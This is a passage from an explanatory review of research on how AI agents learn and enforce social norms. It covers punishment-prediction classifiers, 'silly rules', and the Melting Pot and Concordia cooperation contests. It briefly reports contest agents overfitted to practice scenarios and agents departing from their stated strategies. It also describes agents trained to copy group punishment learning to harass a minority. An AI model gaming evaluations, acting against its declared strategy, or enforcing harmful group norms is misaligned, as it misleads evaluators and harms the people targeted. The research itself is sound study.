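The choice of colour was arbitrary, and some groups settled on blue, which nobody prefers. If a blue berry is worth 1 point to everyone, a red one is worth 2 to half the group and 1 to the rest, or 1.5 on average. A blue group therefore earns a third less than a red one from the same number of berries, and no member is better off with blue.

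Vinitsky and colleagues had to stop training the classifiers after a while. When training continued, the group's earnings in the pollution game rose sharply and then fell. This may be because once punishment has eliminated a behaviour, the classifier gets no more examples of it and stops predicting the group's disapproval. Agents that learned only from punishments they observed themselves did better than ordinary agents but worse than those that learned from every punishment.

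All the agents learned together from the start, so the study shows how a group can develop a norm but not how a newcomer adopts an existing one. The study also involved no people, whose sanctions are harder to interpret. A driver may honk to criticise someone or to warn them, whereas the game makes clear to every agent which events count as punishment.

### Why pointless rules can be useful

Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, found a reason for agents to be cautious about ignoring rules, even those they can recognise as serving no purpose. Their simulated agents gathered berries, one kind of which was poisonous. The poison took effect only after a delay, so agents had trouble connecting it with the berry. They learned to avoid the berry better when eating it was taboo, because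 other agents immediately punished those who ate it.

The researchers then added a taboo against a harmless berry. Agents now lost points for eating it, yet they learned to enforce and obey the taboos faster and more reliably, and they did better in the middle stages of learning. The extra taboo gave them more practice at punishing violations, and they could then apply that skill to the poisonous berry.

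In an invented example, an agent needs 60 chances to learn how to catch and punish an offender. If 2% of its encounters are with agents that have eaten poison, it needs about 3,000 encounters. If another 10% are with agents that have eaten the forbidden harmless berry, it needs only 500.

*Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (2018) had already used a formal model to argue for such "silly rules". In the model, groups with more of these rules achieve higher payoffs if the rules are no burden to follow. If a newcomer sees someone break an important rule once a month and a dress code once a day, the dress code gives it about 30 times as many chances to learn whether the group enforces its rules.

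Both results come from models without people, and both depend on the rules imposing little burden. Still, they suggest that an agent could do damage by dropping every rule it finds pointless, because others may take its behaviour as a sign that the group no longer enforces any of its rules.

### Melting Pot and Concordia: testing the newcomer

Researchers need groups that an agent didn't meet in training to test whether it can fit in with an unfamiliar group. Melting Pot provides them in a collection of simulated games, including the two used by Vinitsky and colleagues. It separates the rules of a game from the background population (the other agents playing it), so researchers can change either one. The Cooperative AI Foundation funded a 2023 contest based on Melting Pot to measure how well agents adapt their cooperative skills to new partners in unforeseen situations.

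A later contest applied the idea to language models, using a text-based simulator called Concordia. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. Agents describe their intended actions in ordinary language, and a program called the Game Master determines what happens. The five settings include friends choosing a pub, merchants haggling over fruit, workers deciding whether to strike, and two villages negotiating an alliance against raiders.

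The contest tests each agent in two modes. In resident mode, copies of the agent make up most of the group, along with a few background players. In visitor mode, the agent joins a group made up mostly of background players. An agent could do well as a resident through habits it shares with its copies, as in self-play. As a visitor among cooperative players, it has to work out how they cooperate and adjust its own behavior to fit.

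The score depends on how many members of the group end up cooperating. The designers decided beforehand which strategies count as cooperative. No people played, but the designers based the background players on common human patterns, such as stubbornness or helping only those who help in return.

Twenty-five teams submitted agents in November 2024. Every agent had to use the same small language model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, so teams could improve only the code around it, such as the agent's memory or the way it planned. The organisers tested the agents in 14 new scenarios. On a scale from 0 (the lowest possible score) to 1 (the highest), the average was 0.426. Only five agents did significantly better than a simple baseline called the rational agent.

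That average combines both modes, so it doesn't show how well the agents did as newcomers. An agent that scored 0.60 as a resident and 0.25 as a visitor would have almost the same average as one that scored 0.43 in both.

Before the contest, the designers labelled each scenario with the skills they thought it required. In a statistical model, the labels for persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions and discouraging antisocial behaviour were each associated with an estimated drop of 10 to 20 percentage points in an agent's expected score. The estimate for conventions is hard to interpret because only one of the five settings has that label, a reality show in which contestants play games such as the prisoner's dilemma, and that setting also requires persuasion, calculation and discouraging bad behaviour.

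Several teams reported that their agents scored much higher in the practice scenarios, which suggests that the teams had tuned the agents too closely to those scenarios. The language model also sometimes produced meaningless replies. It was small even by 2024 standards, so the results are a poor guide to what current models can do.

### Recognising a norm and acting on it

Language models have learned from a vast amount of writing about customs, so they may recognise a norm without seeing anyone punished. But a model that can describe a norm correctly may still break it, much as GPT-4 failed to act on its own predictions in the battle of the sexes.

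Researchers need to test the two abilities separately. They can ask a model whether people in a certain country would approve of an act, and they can put it in a situation where the same norm applies without mentioning the norm. Suppose the model answers correctly about 90 of 100 norms but follows only 60. It then recognises at least 30 norms that it doesn't follow, and a test that only asked questions wouldn't detect this.

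The agents built by Vinitsky and colleagues use one network to predict punishment and another to choose actions. In one comparison, the researchers trained the classifier as usual but kept its predictions from affecting what the agent did. In the Concordia contest, Smith and colleagues had a language model compare each agent's actions with the strategy in its code, and found that agents often departed from it.

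Models may not recognise a group's norms reliably. *Teaching AI Agents to Cooperate* (Centre for Human Progress, 2026), a think tank's description of a research project, cites a 2026 study in which four leading models changed a moral judgement in 0 to 22% of cases when the same considerations came in a different order. If a model gave opposite answers about a group's norm in the same way, at least one answer would be wrong. Pires and colleagues cite evidence that different language models apply very different norms when they judge reputations, and that many of these norms are inconsistent and could not sustain cooperation. These findings concern the models' own judgements, so they don't show how well the models recognise differences between cultures or whether they would act on those differences.

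According to *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation*, the informal rules about enforcing norms, called metanorms, also vary substantially between societies. The Centre for Human Progress describes a 2010 study of 15 populations, from Hadza foragers to wage workers in rural Missouri, in which people from larger communities were more willing to pay to punish unfair offers.

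This is a problem for an agent that learns norms by counting punishments. If people in a small community rarely pay to punish an unfair offer, a classifier that treats inaction as approval will label such offers acceptable. But people may object strongly and show it by gossiping about the offender or avoiding them. Even an agent that had learned the right norm could offend people by enforcing it in a way reserved for members of the group.

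### When an agent should not conform

A group can also punish people for doing the right thing. The Centre for Human Progress points out that sanctions sustain cooperation but also enforce food taboos, clothing customs and sometimes harmful practices. In a town that harasses shopkeepers who serve an unpopular minority, an agent rewarded for punishing as the group does would learn to harass them too. Vinitsky and colleagues acknowledge that in some games their method might select only harmful or deeply unfair norms. They consider this useful for modelling real societies, but it is a serious flaw in an agent that deals with people.

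One reply is to judge norms by a standard that doesn't come from the group's punishments. The Centre for Human Progress plans to do this with the norms its simulated agents settle on. It mentions contractualism, the view that right and wrong depend on what the people affected could agree to. The minority in the example could hardly agree to the town's norm, so an agent using this standard would reject it.

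Such a standard can rule out some norms without choosing among the rest. Two companies that disagree about a fair split may both be following principles that everyone affected could accept. In that case, an agent has good reason to follow the local norm, as a norm-adaptive policy does when it accepts any principle on its list. It also has good reason to follow harmless rules that seem pointless, because they may help with enforcement. It has the strongest reason to refuse when following a norm would harm someone.

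Developers can also separate obeying a norm from enforcing it. In the berry game, the group needed its members to punish free-riders because nobody else would. A human group already enforces its own norms, so an agent that joins it could use the classifier to predict disapproval without getting a reward for punishing others. The agent might still comply with a bad norm to avoid trouble, but it would not add to the pressure on others. This seems a better default for an agent among people, although a group made up mostly of such agents might lose norms it needs.

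A norm that was once acceptable can become outdated. *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* warns that machines may perpetuate old norms if they learn from material such as children's stories, which can reflect old-fashioned ideas about parenting. Records of punishment have the same weakness. Suppose a group punished a behaviour in 90% of 900 recorded cases but now punishes it only 10% of the time. After 100 new cases, the rate over the whole record is (810 + 10)/1,000 = 82%. It falls below one half only after more than 900 new cases, and it would take even longer if agents trained on the old records were punishing people in the meantime.

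An agent that used only the last 100 cases would notice the change much sooner, but it would also forget any norm that people had obeyed so well that nobody had needed punishing recently. This may be what happened to the classifiers that Vinitsky and colleagues allowed to keep learning. If a behaviour no longer occurs, an agent can't tell from punishments alone whether everyone is following the norm against it or the group has abandoned that norm. It would have to ask people whether they still disapprove.
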